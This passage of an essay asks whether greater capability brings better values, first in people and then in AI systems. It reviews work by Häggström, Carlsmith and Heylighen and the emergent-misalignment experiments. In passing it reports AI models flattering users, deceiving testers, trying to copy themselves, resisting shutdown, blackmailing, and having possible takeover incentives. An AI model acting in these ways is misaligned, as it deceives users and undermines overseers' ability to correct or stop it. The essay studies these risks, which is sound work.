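Even the optimistic answer gives little support to the second premise, because it relies on the decency that most people share, whatever their ability.

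## Why capability and good values might go together in people

More able people commit fewer violent crimes and cooperate more when cooperating benefits them, but they don't describe themselves as much kinder. At least six causes could contribute to this pattern, and several may operate at once. Some would still operate in an agent far more able than any person, but others would not, so it matters which ones are real.

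### Reason finds moral truth

On the most ambitious explanation, people can get morality right or wrong, as they can arithmetic, and clever people get more of it right. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues for this in six steps, which rest on three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including true moral beliefs.
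3. Believing that something is wrong motivates an agent not to do it.

If all three hold, more intelligent agents should tend to have better goals, and the essay concludes that a superintelligent one would probably be moral.

Some people find support for this in history. The philosopher Peter Singer describes moral progress as an expanding circle of concern that grew from family and tribe to include other nations and races. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He says that if he regards knowledge as a means of moral betterment, he can't accept the orthogonality thesis in its practical form. He allows for exceptions, such as people with IQs of 180 who mostly care about heroin, and accepts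 at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

Statisticians can draw two traits as arrows so that the correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of 0.26 is an angle of about 75 degrees. A correlation of 0.1 is an angle of about 84 degrees, which is hard to tell by eye from the right angle that represents zero correlation.

Aaronson also calls the Second World War a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people. But many of the Jewish scientists he lists would have been in danger from the Nazis whatever their moral views, and the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. The war is good evidence that states lose the scientists they persecute, but much weaker evidence that intelligence improves anyone's values.

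*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* makes a more philosophical case, using an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain, except pain that falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will feel just as bad when it comes as it would on any other day. This seems irrational. If a desire can be irrational, perhaps a sufficiently rational mind would drop it, and would drop an obsession with paperclips for the same reason.

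But Parfit's man has made no mistake of fact or logic. He knows which operation will hurt more and when, so it isn't clear what he would learn by being more intelligent. If we refuse to call anyone fully intelligent until they want sensible things, we only make the link between intelligence and sensible desires true by definition.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) groups three assumptions under the name "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each of them: that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them.

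Häggström's main objection is to the step from knowledge to action. He imagines a superintelligent AI that wants only to win games of Go and is considering whether to kill everyone. It could easily work out that this would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the total pleasure in the world. Its likely reaction would be "Yes, but so what", because it cares only about Go. The only standard it has for judging another goal is its present goal, and switching would usually mean fewer wins, so it doesn't switch. Häggström concedes that this argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal, which the Tall Order denies. He is skeptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out.

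The link between knowing what is right and doing it looks weak in people too. Ethics professors have stricter moral opinions than other professors but behave about the same. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, point out that some people with psychopathic traits may know they ought to help others but feel no sympathy for them. A moral realist can reply that humans are weak-willed and that a fully rational agent would do what it knew to be right. That may be true, but if moral knowledge leads to good conduct only in agents more rational than people, it can't explain why ability and good conduct would go together in people, and human behavior is no evidence that it has this effect.

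The link between intelligence and good goals could also be weak even if all the premises are true on average. Suppose intelligence correlates at 0.5 with true moral beliefs, and those beliefs correlate at 0.5 with good goals. If intelligence affects goals in no other way, its correlation with good goals is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both correlations are 0.3 instead, the result is 0.09.

An optimist also needs the moral truth to be good for us. If the best possible world is the one with the most pleasure, a powerful agent acting on this might replace humans with beings that get more pleasure from the same resources. Häggström notes that Bostrom discussed this possibility and suggested a compromise in which we would keep the Milky Way and give up nearly everything else. An agent that followed Kant might refuse to lie to us or kill us but care little whether our lives went well.

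If reason leads people to moral truth and motivates them to follow it, greater ability should make them behave better, even when good behavior requires a sacrifice and nobody is watching. The Israeli soldiers who reported their die rolls honestly fit this prediction. Moral knowledge should also predict conduct better than general intelligence does, but the ethics professors don't fit that pattern.

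### Reflection removes confused beliefs

Thinking can improve people's values even if there are no moral truths to find, because many bad values depend on false factual beliefs. Villagers who believe an old woman's curse killed their cattle may drive her out with a clear conscience. If they learned about cattle disease, they would leave her alone, even though their basic aims hadn't changed.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris argues that an aversion to another race usually rests on false claims about that group or on reckless generalization. He doubts that it is a gut reaction like a fear of spiders, and he therefore sees education and clearer reasoning as the obvious remedy.

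People can be confused about their own aims as well. Häggström thinks our goals are flexible largely because we don't know what we want, so we try one life goal after another until something seems to fit. One commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* says people are often irrational in antisocial ways because this helps them deceive others. A manager who sincerely believes he earned the whole bonus will argue for it more convincingly than one who knows he didn't. Honest reflection would make him fairer but less convincing, so he has a good reason to avoid it.

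As a person reflects, her values may shift and eventually settle. The orthogonality thesis suggests that they could settle almost anywhere, while the Tall Order allows only one place. Häggström credits Armstrong with pointing out that the number of possible endpoints could be somewhere in between. In that case, people who start with similar values might well end up agreeing, but a mind that started with different values might settle elsewhere. Agreement among thoughtful people would then be stronger evidence that they started with similar values than that reasoning leads every mind to the same ones.

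Consistent values needn't be kind, either. A slave owner who believes that everyone deserves to be free can become consistent by freeing his slaves or by giving up the belief.

Some prejudice may not depend on beliefs at all. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, agree that education helps against racism, but they don't think it removes every hostile reaction to outsiders. They suspect that anti-racism is often a façade, and that the hostility behind it can turn violent when resources run short, as they think happened in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Savulescu also cites a finding by one of his students that propranolol, a blood pressure drug, reduces unconscious racism, presumably without giving people any reason to change their beliefs.

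Harris replies that racist behavior is the main problem, and that people can learn to be ashamed of their prejudices and not act on them. That seems right, but shame and restraint are different from having true beliefs.

If ability improves values by removing false beliefs, it should be linked most closely to the values that depend on factual beliefs. The questionnaire results fit this quite well, since intelligence correlates with tolerance but hardly at all with compassion or honesty. This is probably the best evidence for the explanation, although more able people may become more tolerant just because they spend more time at universities, where tolerance is fashionable.

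### Foresight and self-control

People can mean well and still do harm because they act in haste or don't think ahead. In *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (2015), a public debate held in Belgrade, Harris and Savulescu agreed about Ritalin, a drug for attention deficit disorder. Savulescu said that poor impulse control can make children violent and also makes it hard for them to learn and make friends, and that Ritalin helps them do what they already know is right. Harris was more interested in its effect on their schoolwork. If both are right, the same drug can make a child better at school and better behaved without changing what she values.

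Foresight also prevents harm that nobody intended. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have global village idiots and that one of them might be enough to cause a disaster. A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* suspects that many coordination failures happen because people are stupid, not just because they are evil. Fishermen who don't understand how fast fish breed may empty a lake they all want to keep stocked.

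However, self-control is useful for almost any goal, including harmful ones. Someone planning to poison a relative for money needs patience, a steady hand and a good idea of what the police will look for.

If abler people behave better because they stop and think, ability should reduce impulsive harm, such as a fight outside a bar, much more than harm that takes planning, such as a long-running fraud. Police records can't test this properly, because able fraudsters are harder to catch. A fairer test would be to make people wait before they act. If the explanation is right, the delay should improve the behavior of less able people more, because abler people already stop and think.

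### Incentives

Able people may also behave well because they have more to lose. A surgeon who goes to prison for assault loses a career that took 15 years to build, while a man with no job or prospect of one loses less. Able people are also more likely to work with the same clients and colleagues for decades, so a reputation for honesty is worth more to them. The results of the repeated games fit this explanation, since the high scorers became much more cooperative than the low scorers only when cooperating was reliably to their advantage.

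But ability also makes it easier to get away with cheating. The expected cost of cheating is the chance of getting caught times the loss if caught. Suppose a clerk would lose $200,000 in future earnings and has a 20% chance of getting caught, so cheating costs him $40,000 on average. A lawyer would lose $1 million but has only a 5% chance of getting caught, so cheating costs her $50,000 on average, and she has slightly more reason to be honest than the clerk. If she were good enough at hiding it to cut her chance of getting caught to 3%, her expected cost would fall to $30,000, and she would have less reason to be honest than he does. Incentives alone can therefore make the correlation between ability and honesty either positive or negative.

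Incentives to treat people well also depend on those people having something to offer or some way to punish. A shopkeeper whose customers can go elsewhere has much more reason to be polite than a colonial governor whose subjects can't.

Incentives can change an agent's goals as well as its conduct. Häggström imagines an AI that wants paperclips and is captured by a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. If the captive rewrites its own goal to match, its captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The captive agrees because giving up its goal is the best way to get paperclips. People rarely bargain this explicitly, but a lawyer who joins a firm for the salary may come to believe in its clients. Incentives change goals this way only when someone is strong enough to make the offer.

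If incentives explain the link, it should be strong where the law works and people meet repeatedly, and it should disappear when people act in secret or deal with someone only once. Most of the experiments fit this prediction. The Israeli soldiers' honesty is again hard to explain this way, unless they were honest because they feared suspicion.

### Social instincts and upbringing

Nearly everyone has some natural concern for other people, and nearly every parent teaches children not to hurt others. Harris thinks evolution has given us a vigorous sense of justice. He also gives much of the credit to traditional upbringing, in which children learn to imagine themselves in someone else's position. On this view, ability adds little to people's motives but makes people better at acting on the motives they have. If two doctors care equally about a patient, the abler one is more likely to notice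 the tumor.

This would explain why ability has almost no correlation with self-described kindness even though most people, able or not, are fairly decent. It would also explain why more able people might truthfully say they help others more.

One commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* suggests that morality is what being a social species feels like from the inside. Talking lions or naked mole rats might have a rather different morality. This is speculative, but if it is right, our morality depends on what kind of animal we are as well as how intelligent we are.

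People also tend to care only about members of their own group. Persson and Savulescu accept that we have an evolved sense of justice but think it applies largely within our own group. They quote the primatologist Frans de Waal, who argues that hostility to outsiders strengthened solidarity within groups until morality emerged. They also quote Steven Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century, which killed 100 million people, would have killed two billion if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society.

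Estimates for tribal societies are uncertain, but if Pinker's is roughly right, the risk of dying in war fell about twentyfold while human instincts hardly changed. Something else must then have caused most of the decline, probably laws, trade and what people teach their children. So good instincts aren't enough to keep people peaceful, and neither is intelligence when a tribe wants its neighbors' land.

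If ability only helps people act on motives they already have, more capable people should do more good when helping takes skill, but they should be no more generous when it takes only willingness, as with dropping a coin in a collection box. They should also be better at hurting outsiders when their group is at war.

### Common causes

Ability and good conduct may go together because both depend on something else, not because ability improves conduct. A serious illness in early childhood might damage a boy's concentration, lowering his test scores, and also make him irritable, so that he gets into fights. Good schools might both raise test scores and teach manners. If so, improving a child's ability alone would not improve his conduct.

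In the Swedish comparison of brothers, shared family background seemed to explain about a third of the link with violence. Some of the rest could still come from common causes that differ between brothers, like a head injury or a bad teacher.

The Ritalin example fits this explanation as well as it fits the self-control one, because attention problems harm both schoolwork and behavior. Whether attention is a common cause or part of capability depends partly on how we define capability. We could count it as part of capability because a person who can't concentrate is worse at achieving almost any goal. But intelligence tests measure concentration only indirectly, so in a study based on test scores it can act as a separate cause.

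The best test of these explanations would be to raise people's ability and change nothing else. If common causes explain the whole link, training that improves people's reasoning but not their health, temper or the company they keep should not change their conduct. If any of the other explanations is right, the training should improve at least some kinds of conduct.

### Whether better reasoning is enough

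These explanations have practical consequences for people who want to improve human beings. Philosophers have argued for years about whether cognitive enhancement, which uses drugs, brain stimulation or other methods to improve memory, attention or reasoning, would also make people's motives or conduct better, which is called moral enhancement.

Persson and Savulescu think it would be dangerous to rely on that. Their argument runs as follows:

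1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do equally great good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it possible for small groups or even individuals to kill millions.
3. In a huge population, a few people will want to do this, even if nearly everyone is decent.
4. We can't expect moral enhancement strong enough to prevent it any time soon.

They conclude that faster scientific progress is bad in one respect until we have effective moral enhancement. The third step doesn't require a gloomy view of human nature, because even one person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

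Harris calls the first step implausible and gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 helped stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people. He also cites the eradication of smallpox. Persson and Savulescu reply that almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few of us ever get the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if you remove one card. They seem to be right that ordinary people rarely get that chance. Harris is right that some benefits are enormous and lasting, but this matters little if a single attack could end everything.

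Harris fears that if cognitive enhancement has to wait for moral enhancement, people will die whom faster science could have saved. Gordon and Ragonese add in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that the delay would also threaten the development of moral enhancement. But Persson and Savulescu say they never wanted to stop cognitive enhancement, and they want researchers to pursue both.

Harris disagrees more deeply with Persson and Savulescu about what makes people behave well. He calls science and education "our only proven form of moral enhancement to date" and thinks they have greatly reduced racism in the last hundred years. Persson and Savulescu think people have improved morally rather little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, at least compared with their technology. This is hard to settle from history because schooling, wealth, law and public opinion all changed together. Harris also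 lists legislation and public disapproval among the things that reduced racism, and these give people incentives as well as arguments.

Harris also worries that a drug that increases sympathy could make things worse, because someone who felt more for the person in pain in front of him might neglect people in greater need whom he can't see. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, a review of the dispute, quotes his view that a moral person must be able to defend what she does, and that "I just felt like it" is never enough. This is a good point about justifying actions, but it doesn't explain what gets people to act.

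Persson and Savulescu have the better argument on that question. They quote Harris as saying that to help the global poor, he just has to know what is right and that he ought to do it. Yet Harris admits that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. He thinks they need to stiffen their sinews, and Persson and Savulescu reply that this can only mean having stronger motivation. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, another reply to Harris, similarly argues that we may all have the capacity to be moral, but temptation often keeps us from using it.

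Men and women differ in agreeableness without a matching difference in general intelligence, which also suggests that kindness and reasoning ability can vary separately. Persson and Savulescu cite women's greater empathy as evidence that altruism has a biological basis, but upbringing could also produce this difference in empathy.

The two sides partly agree. Persson and Savulescu accept that sympathy is often misdirected and that people also need sound judgment, and Harris says he doesn't oppose moral enhancement as such. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) goes further and argues that we can't cleanly separate cognitive from moral enhancement, because some moral goods are essential to cognitive flourishing. That is plausible for some virtues, such as fairness, since a scientist who is unfair to her rivals' evidence will make more mistakes. But a scientist can treat evidence fairly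 and still use her skill to harm people, for example by making nerve gas.

If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder and moral enhancement cured 99% of them, about 80 would be left worldwide. Persson and Savulescu's third step is therefore a problem for their own remedy as well as for Harris's.

### What each cause predicts

Two changes would help to separate the causes. An agent could become much more capable than any person, or it could stop depending on others, so that nobody could reward, punish or replace it. The table treats each cause as if it worked alone, but in practice an agent could lose its incentives to behave well and still keep its social instincts.

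| Cause | If the agent becomes much abler | If it no longer depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Reason finds moral truth | Its values keep improving, which helps us only if the truth is good for us | No change |
| Reflection removes confused beliefs | Its values improve until it runs out of false beliefs, then depend on where it started | Little change, as long as it still examines its beliefs |
| Foresight and self-control | It has fewer accidents and outbursts, but pursues harmful goals more effectively too | It stays careful, but no longer needs to be careful of us |
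| Incentives | Could go either way, since it has more to lose but is harder to catch | Its reason to behave well disappears |
| Social instincts and upbringing | Its motives stay the same, but it acts on them more effectively, both for its own group and against others | Its concern for others remains, but mainly for those it counts as its own |
| Common causes | No change, unless whatever made it abler also improves its conduct | No change |

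## Whether the human causes are present in AI systems

The third premise of the human analogy is that whatever links capability and good values in people is also present in AI systems. Without this premise, we could infer little about AI systems from even a strong link in people.

Someone who speaks fluent Finnish usually knows how to behave in a sauna, because most fluent speakers grew up in Finland and learned both there. A translation program also produces fluent Finnish, but it didn't learn the language by growing up in Finland, so its fluency isn't evidence that it knows about saunas. We can extend a pattern from people to machines only if the machines share its cause. Sharing one half of the pattern, such as fluent Finnish or high test scores, isn't enough.

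But a program trained on thousands of Finnish novels would probably know a lot about saunas, because novelists write about them. Fluency and sauna manners would go together again, but for a different reason, and the link might fail in different cases.

Only some of the human causes may be present in AI systems. Suppose the correlation between ability and kindness in people is 0.1, and half of it comes from causes that AI systems lack. If the other half carries over unchanged, the correlation in AI systems would be 0.05, and the more capable of two systems would be the kinder one about 52% of the time.

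### The six causes in a language model

Developers build a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further by rewarding good outputs. For example, people may rate its answers, or a program may check whether its code works.

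If reason finds moral truth, as some philosophers think, a machine that can reason could find it too, even if it resembled people in no other way. But for this cause to produce good values, moral knowledge must also motivate whoever has it, and that seems especially doubtful for language models. A model can learn what people have written about why murder is wrong in the same way that it learns the rules of cricket, and knowing those rules doesn't give it a motive to win a match.

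Reflection could correct some of a model's false beliefs and so remove any bad behavior that depends on them. But much of the bad behavior that worries developers doesn't seem to come from factual mistakes. For example, if raters prefer answers that flatter them, training can make a model flatter people. The model may correctly classify a user's business plan as hopeless and still praise it, so better knowledge of business won't make it more honest.

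Foresight is the human cause most likely to carry over to AI systems. A more capable coding assistant is more likely to notice that a command would delete a customer's files, and this doesn't require human biology. Consistency may carry over too. A model that forgets an instruction halfway through a long task resembles the low scorers in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But as in people, foresight and consistency are just as useful for harmful goals as for good ones.

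Incentives depend on how people use the system. A model has no career to lose, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models don't learn from the prompts they receive, because developers freeze their internal settings after training. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, but this deters the model only if it has an aim that retraining would frustrate. A model with such an aim might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Reward during training isn't quite an incentive, because it makes whatever produced the rewarded answer more likely whether or not the model wants the reward.

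Language models have no evolved sympathy and no parents. But the text they learn from reflects how the people who wrote it were raised, and rewarding a model for polite and honest answers teaches it some of what parents teach children. How far this training replaces a human childhood is the most disputed part of the third premise.

The common causes of capability and values in people, such as childhood illness and good schools, have no close counterpart in a model. AI development may have common causes of its own, since a company with more money can build a more capable model and test it more thoroughly for bad behavior. The resulting link would be much like the one between size and safety in rockets, and it would last only as long as companies kept testing.

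### Values that people learn and values that people write down

Some alignment researchers think pessimists neglect the best evidence available. People are the only general intelligences known to have human values, and there are billions of them, so how those values form should tell us something about producing them in a machine. A child's genes can't contain the idea of her little brother or of democracy. She learns to care about them, starting from simple signals like hunger, pain and a parent's smile. On this view, a brain learns partly by predicting what will happen next and partly from reward, which is roughly how developers train language models.

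These researchers also use evidence about people to argue against some of the stranger thought experiments about AI, such as one in which an AI has to make an exact copy of a strawberry and then do nothing else. Nobody seems to have raised a child who cared about little besides copying a strawberry, so perhaps minds that learn as people do rarely end up with a single odd goal.

This is a good reason to study how children come to care about others, but a much weaker reason to expect capable AI to be kind. Human learning gives nearly everyone some basic decency, whatever their ability, but it also produces bullies, because people can find it rewarding to humiliate a rival. AI developers do have one advantage over parents, but it comes from a difference between machines and people. Developers can choose what to reward, while parents can't choose what their child's brain finds rewarding.

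Language models also have a more direct connection with people, because they learn from what people write. In human writing, certain traits tend to appear together. A character who returns a lost wallet early in a story probably won't rob someone later, and a model has to learn patterns like this to predict text well. If developers then train the model to act as an honest assistant, it may also become more patient and kind.

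Experiments on emergent misalignment support this idea. Researchers gave language models extra training on examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security holes and didn't warn the user. Some of the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving harmful advice. When the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the models mostly didn't behave badly in other conversations. The code was just as insecure in both cases, so the difference seems to come from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

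A common explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and later training selects among these personas. An assistant that secretly gives users insecure code is probably malicious or careless, so training on such examples makes the model act like a malicious or careless person in other situations too. This fits the results well, but the model isn't behaving much like a person, since a programmer whose boss makes him write sloppy code doesn't usually start giving people dangerous advice outside work.

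The experiments are evidence that bad traits go together with other bad traits. The human analogy depends on a different claim, that ability goes together with good traits. If anything, the experiments count against that claim, because a short round of extra training could make a model malicious without first making it stupid.

AI systems might still learn a link between ability and goodness from their training text. Myers and Everett's participants expected intelligent agents to be more moral, and writers who share this expectation will tend to write about wise and kind experts. A model that imitates a brilliant doctor may therefore also imitate a conscientious one. The model would then be learning the link that people imagine, which could be stronger than the real one. But human writing also contains plenty of brilliant villains, and in many stories about AI the machines turn on their makers.

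This kind of bundling also works only for abilities the model learns by imitating capable people. Suppose developers reward a model for finding security holes until it is better at this than anyone whose writing it has read. None of those writers had that level of skill, so the model has no example of the character that goes with it. The case for transfer is therefore weaker for systems that get more of their ability from reward and less from human text.

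### Different minds in a different social position

A language model differs from a person in how it is built, what its training rewards and its place in society. Some of what links ability and conduct in people may depend on details of the human brain that nobody has copied into a machine. The difference in rewards is clearer. A child gets on with her friends partly because she likes them, while developers reward a model for producing answers that users like. Heylighen thinks this makes AI submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. He also notes that chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions, and that the results have included psychosis and suicide.

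People also have reputations to protect and colleagues they will meet again. A model can run as thousands of copies at once and keeps no memory of a conversation that a user deletes, so it lacks much of what makes a good reputation valuable to capable people. Some of this may be an advantage, because a system that can't hold a grudge won't take revenge.

Making a model more human-like wouldn't necessarily make it safer. Developers want systems that accept shutdown and retraining, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people generally resist death and brainwashing. If a very human-like model learned that it worked without pay and that its developer could rewrite its mind, it might react much as a human would.

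### How human-like safe motives need to be

Carlsmith discusses this question in a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He wrote the critique shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to good behavior in training. In their view, a superintelligent system of this kind would prefer a world that is worthless to us and would be powerful enough to create it.

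Carlsmith calls an AI's motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whatever their content. An AI that wanted paperclips, as we understand paperclips, would have human-like motives even though no human wants what it wants. He asks whether we can describe an AI's motives in our own terms, and whether it would be dangerous if we couldn't, which is a different question from whether AI will share our values.

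Carlsmith isn't sure that AI systems' motives will be very strange. Models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human text early in training, so later training can build on them. Models also behave fairly well in many situations that weren't in their training. Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat failures as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat successes as evidence that it's easy. For example, they cite Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious for its hostile replies, but ignore the lack of more chatbots like it. This complaint is fair, because if a hostile chatbot should make us more worried, the absence of one should make us at least slightly less worried.

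Still, Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that a closer look would reveal strange motives in current models. He describes the recorded reasoning of some models in research on scheming as creepy. In other tests, models have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere or resisted shutdown. He says they have mostly done so for reasons we can recognize, like finishing a task, rather than as part of some alien long-term plan.

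He mainly argues that even if AI has strange motives, they needn't be fatal, and that the danger depends on what we ask the system to do. An AI trusted to reshape the whole future would need almost perfect values, because it would push any small error to an extreme. An AI that follows instructions only has to refuse certain actions, such as seizing power.

Suppose one AI cares about honesty, and another cares about "schmonesty", Carlsmith's word for a slightly different concept that led to the same behavior in training. The schmonest AI isn't necessarily unsafe. Two honest people may disagree about whether a surprise party involves lying, and you can still trust both of them with your savings. Similarly, image classifiers clearly don't see as we do, since tiny changes that would fool no person can make them mislabel a picture, but they still recognize most new photos of cats.

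This works best when the system doesn't search for exceptions. Suppose schmonesty rules out 999 of every 1,000 dishonest plans. If an AI happens to think of one dishonest plan, it will almost certainly reject it. But if it searches through 10,000 dishonest plans for one that would make its owner rich, schmonesty will allow about ten, and the AI may well pick one of them. Carlsmith recognizes this problem, which AI researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbor, and says it would also affect a system with perfectly human ideas of honesty.

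He also thinks the AI should refuse to lie now, as an honest person might, even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. It shouldn't try to minimize the total number of lies, because that goal could give it a reason to seek power. If the rule against lying has too little weight, a big enough prize will outweigh it, and if it has too much, the AI may be too worried about breaking the rule to do anything useful.

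Yudkowsky and Soares think that at least one of an AI's many drives will be impossible to satisfy fully, so it will always gain something from taking over. Carlsmith replies that a small gain is enough to motivate a takeover only if the AI has almost no reason against it. An AI may dislike the methods involved or fear the consequences of failing, and developers can limit its opportunities. This is a good reply for systems that people can still restrain. It is less reassuring for a system so powerful that it would be almost certain to succeed, and Carlsmith is more hopeful about intermediate systems than about superintelligence.

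The comparison with image classifiers is also limited because an AI with hidden aims might behave well in order to pass its tests, while a classifier doesn't try to mislead anyone about how it will label the next picture. Carlsmith says he is very worried about this, and treats it as a separate problem that developers must solve before they can learn much from good behavior in tests.

If he is right, the third premise could be false and AI could still be safe, because safety doesn't require human-like motives. But his argument isn't evidence that safety improves with capability. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives, and wants researchers to find another option before anyone builds superintelligence.

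### Whether intelligence has values built in

Heylighen offers a different reason to expect capable AI to be decent. He argues that intelligence and values can't be separated in living things, since both evolved to keep the organism alive. An animal spits out a bitter berry without first having to learn that it may be poisonous. Its eyes and ears pick out food and danger and ignore most other things. On this account, an organism never starts with a neutral picture of the world and then adds goals to it.

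Heylighen doesn't think AI systems have inherent values of this sort. They don't have to find food or repair themselves, and people select them for usefulness instead of survival. He concludes that they have no motive to dominate us. But he thinks language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because the text they learn from contains both. A model will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a word like "wrong". He therefore thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

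Heylighen supports this with an argument about the limits of computation. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10^88 ways, far too many to check. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10^2000 forms. No intelligent system can consider every option, so it needs some sense of what is relevant, which Heylighen says values supply. He argues that a model designing a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He also argues that an AI whose only goal was making paperclips would have no way to narrow its search, so it could never conquer the world.

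In this argument, "values" means both knowing what is relevant to a goal and knowing what is right. A pike notices minnows because it wants to eat them, so its values shape what it perceives, but those values aren't good for the minnows. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness. Even if every evolved mind has values built in, that is no reason to expect the more intelligent ones to be kinder.

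A single-minded system can also narrow its search. Chess programs play far better than people without checking 10^88 games because they can judge which moves look promising, and all of those judgments serve the one goal of winning. An AI that wanted only paperclips could similarly learn which plans tend to produce them. It could also ignore improbable obstacles rather than list every possible one.

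But Heylighen's point about text is much stronger. Describing the systems people build can't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds are possible. But to predict what those systems will be like, we need to know how training on human text affects them. If models learn facts and values from the same books, a model that learns better might learn more of both. That would be a common cause of capability and good values, although it doesn't operate in the same form in people.

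Training a model to predict text can improve its understanding of morality without giving it good values. The model gets better at predicting what a nurse would say, but also what a murderer would say, and this skill doesn't determine which of them it will act like.

Heylighen's claim that a model would never suggest human flesh is also too confident, since he accepts that people can get around a model's safeguards and that a model might blackmail a user's boss to save the user's job. Even without a survival instinct, a model may resist shutdown because it can't finish its task if someone turns it off, and some of the tests Carlsmith mentions look like this. Training by reward adds to the problem because it can favor any shortcut that scores well, even one a decent person wouldn't take.

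### Evolution as a warning

The best-known comparison between humans and AI in this debate supports pessimism. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares argues that an AI's capabilities may improve suddenly without its good behavior keeping up. His main analogy is to natural selection, which favored apes that passed on more of their genes. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they couldn't reason about inclusive genetic fitness. When their descendants became able to reason about it, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and many now use contraception.

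Human ability, however, extended to things natural selection had never rewarded. People reached the moon without generations of selection for better rocket engineers. Soares expects the same pattern in AI, with its skills, but not its aims, carrying over to new problems.

The analogy becomes weaker if we ask for a shared cause here too. Critics say that human ability grew rapidly because of culture. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, and only its genes could pass anything on. One critic supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If even one ten-thousandth of what people learned reached the next generation, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

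These figures are only illustrative, but the general point is sound. Culture could preserve a huge amount of learning that was otherwise being lost. AI developers don't waste learning in this way, because they train one large model directly instead of training billions of small learners and discarding each one. The critic compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses land mines as hubcaps. Other carmakers needn't worry about this if they use ordinary hubcaps.

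The critic also disputes what the analogy implies about aims. A woman in Helsinki who takes the birth control pill learned her desires in Helsinki, not on the savanna. Modern people are therefore more like a new AI system with different training than like an old system in a new situation.

A person's desires may be new, but her genes are old, and they still affect what she finds rewarding. A taste for sugar helped human ancestors find ripe fruit, and now it leads people to buy ice cream. Similarly, whatever training puts into an AI could produce new results under later conditions.

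Carlsmith has a better reply, which is that natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors want genetic fitness directly, because they had no such concept, whereas language models learn about honesty early. He adds that simple tests would have shown that our ancestors didn't care about fitness for its own sake. AI developers can run such tests, which natural selection couldn't do.

Another objection is that natural selection has no clear goal for people to depart from. Biologists usually measure a gene variant's success relative to its rivals. If the number of copies of one variant grows by 20% per generation and another's by 50%, the second becomes more common, though both are growing. Making more copies than rival variants isn't a goal that a whole species could achieve or fail to achieve. But this hardly matters for the analogy, because most people don't care much about spreading their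 genes, whether that means making more copies or outcompeting rival variants.

Pessimists can also revise the analogy so that it doesn't depend on evolution being clumsy. In this version, an intelligent teacher raises the people of a small village, praising what she likes and correcting what she doesn't, then leaves them alone for ten thousand years. She may have taught them well about theft and cruelty, but nothing about contraception, video games or designing their own children. They would have to decide for themselves how her lessons applied to these, and she might be horrified by the result.

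The revised analogy fits AI systems that keep learning and inventing things after their developers stop checking on them, but it fits a chatbot with fixed settings much less well. The critic who uses the hubcap example accepts that AI could advance very quickly by doing AI research or seeking out its own training data, but still expects current safety methods to work mostly as they do now. This is a reasonable guess for improvements similar to past ones, but nobody has yet tested it on ten thousand years' worth of change.

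The critics' demand for a shared cause applies equally to reassuring analogies. If we dismiss the analogy to evolution because its causes are absent from AI development, we can't also assume that intelligent machines will behave well just because intelligent Swedes do.

### Dog breeding as an alternative

Some people think dog breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because a breeder chooses which animals mate and what conditions they live in. AI developers similarly choose a model's training text and what to reward.

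| Process | Who chooses what to reward? | How does the learner change? | Can it understand the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
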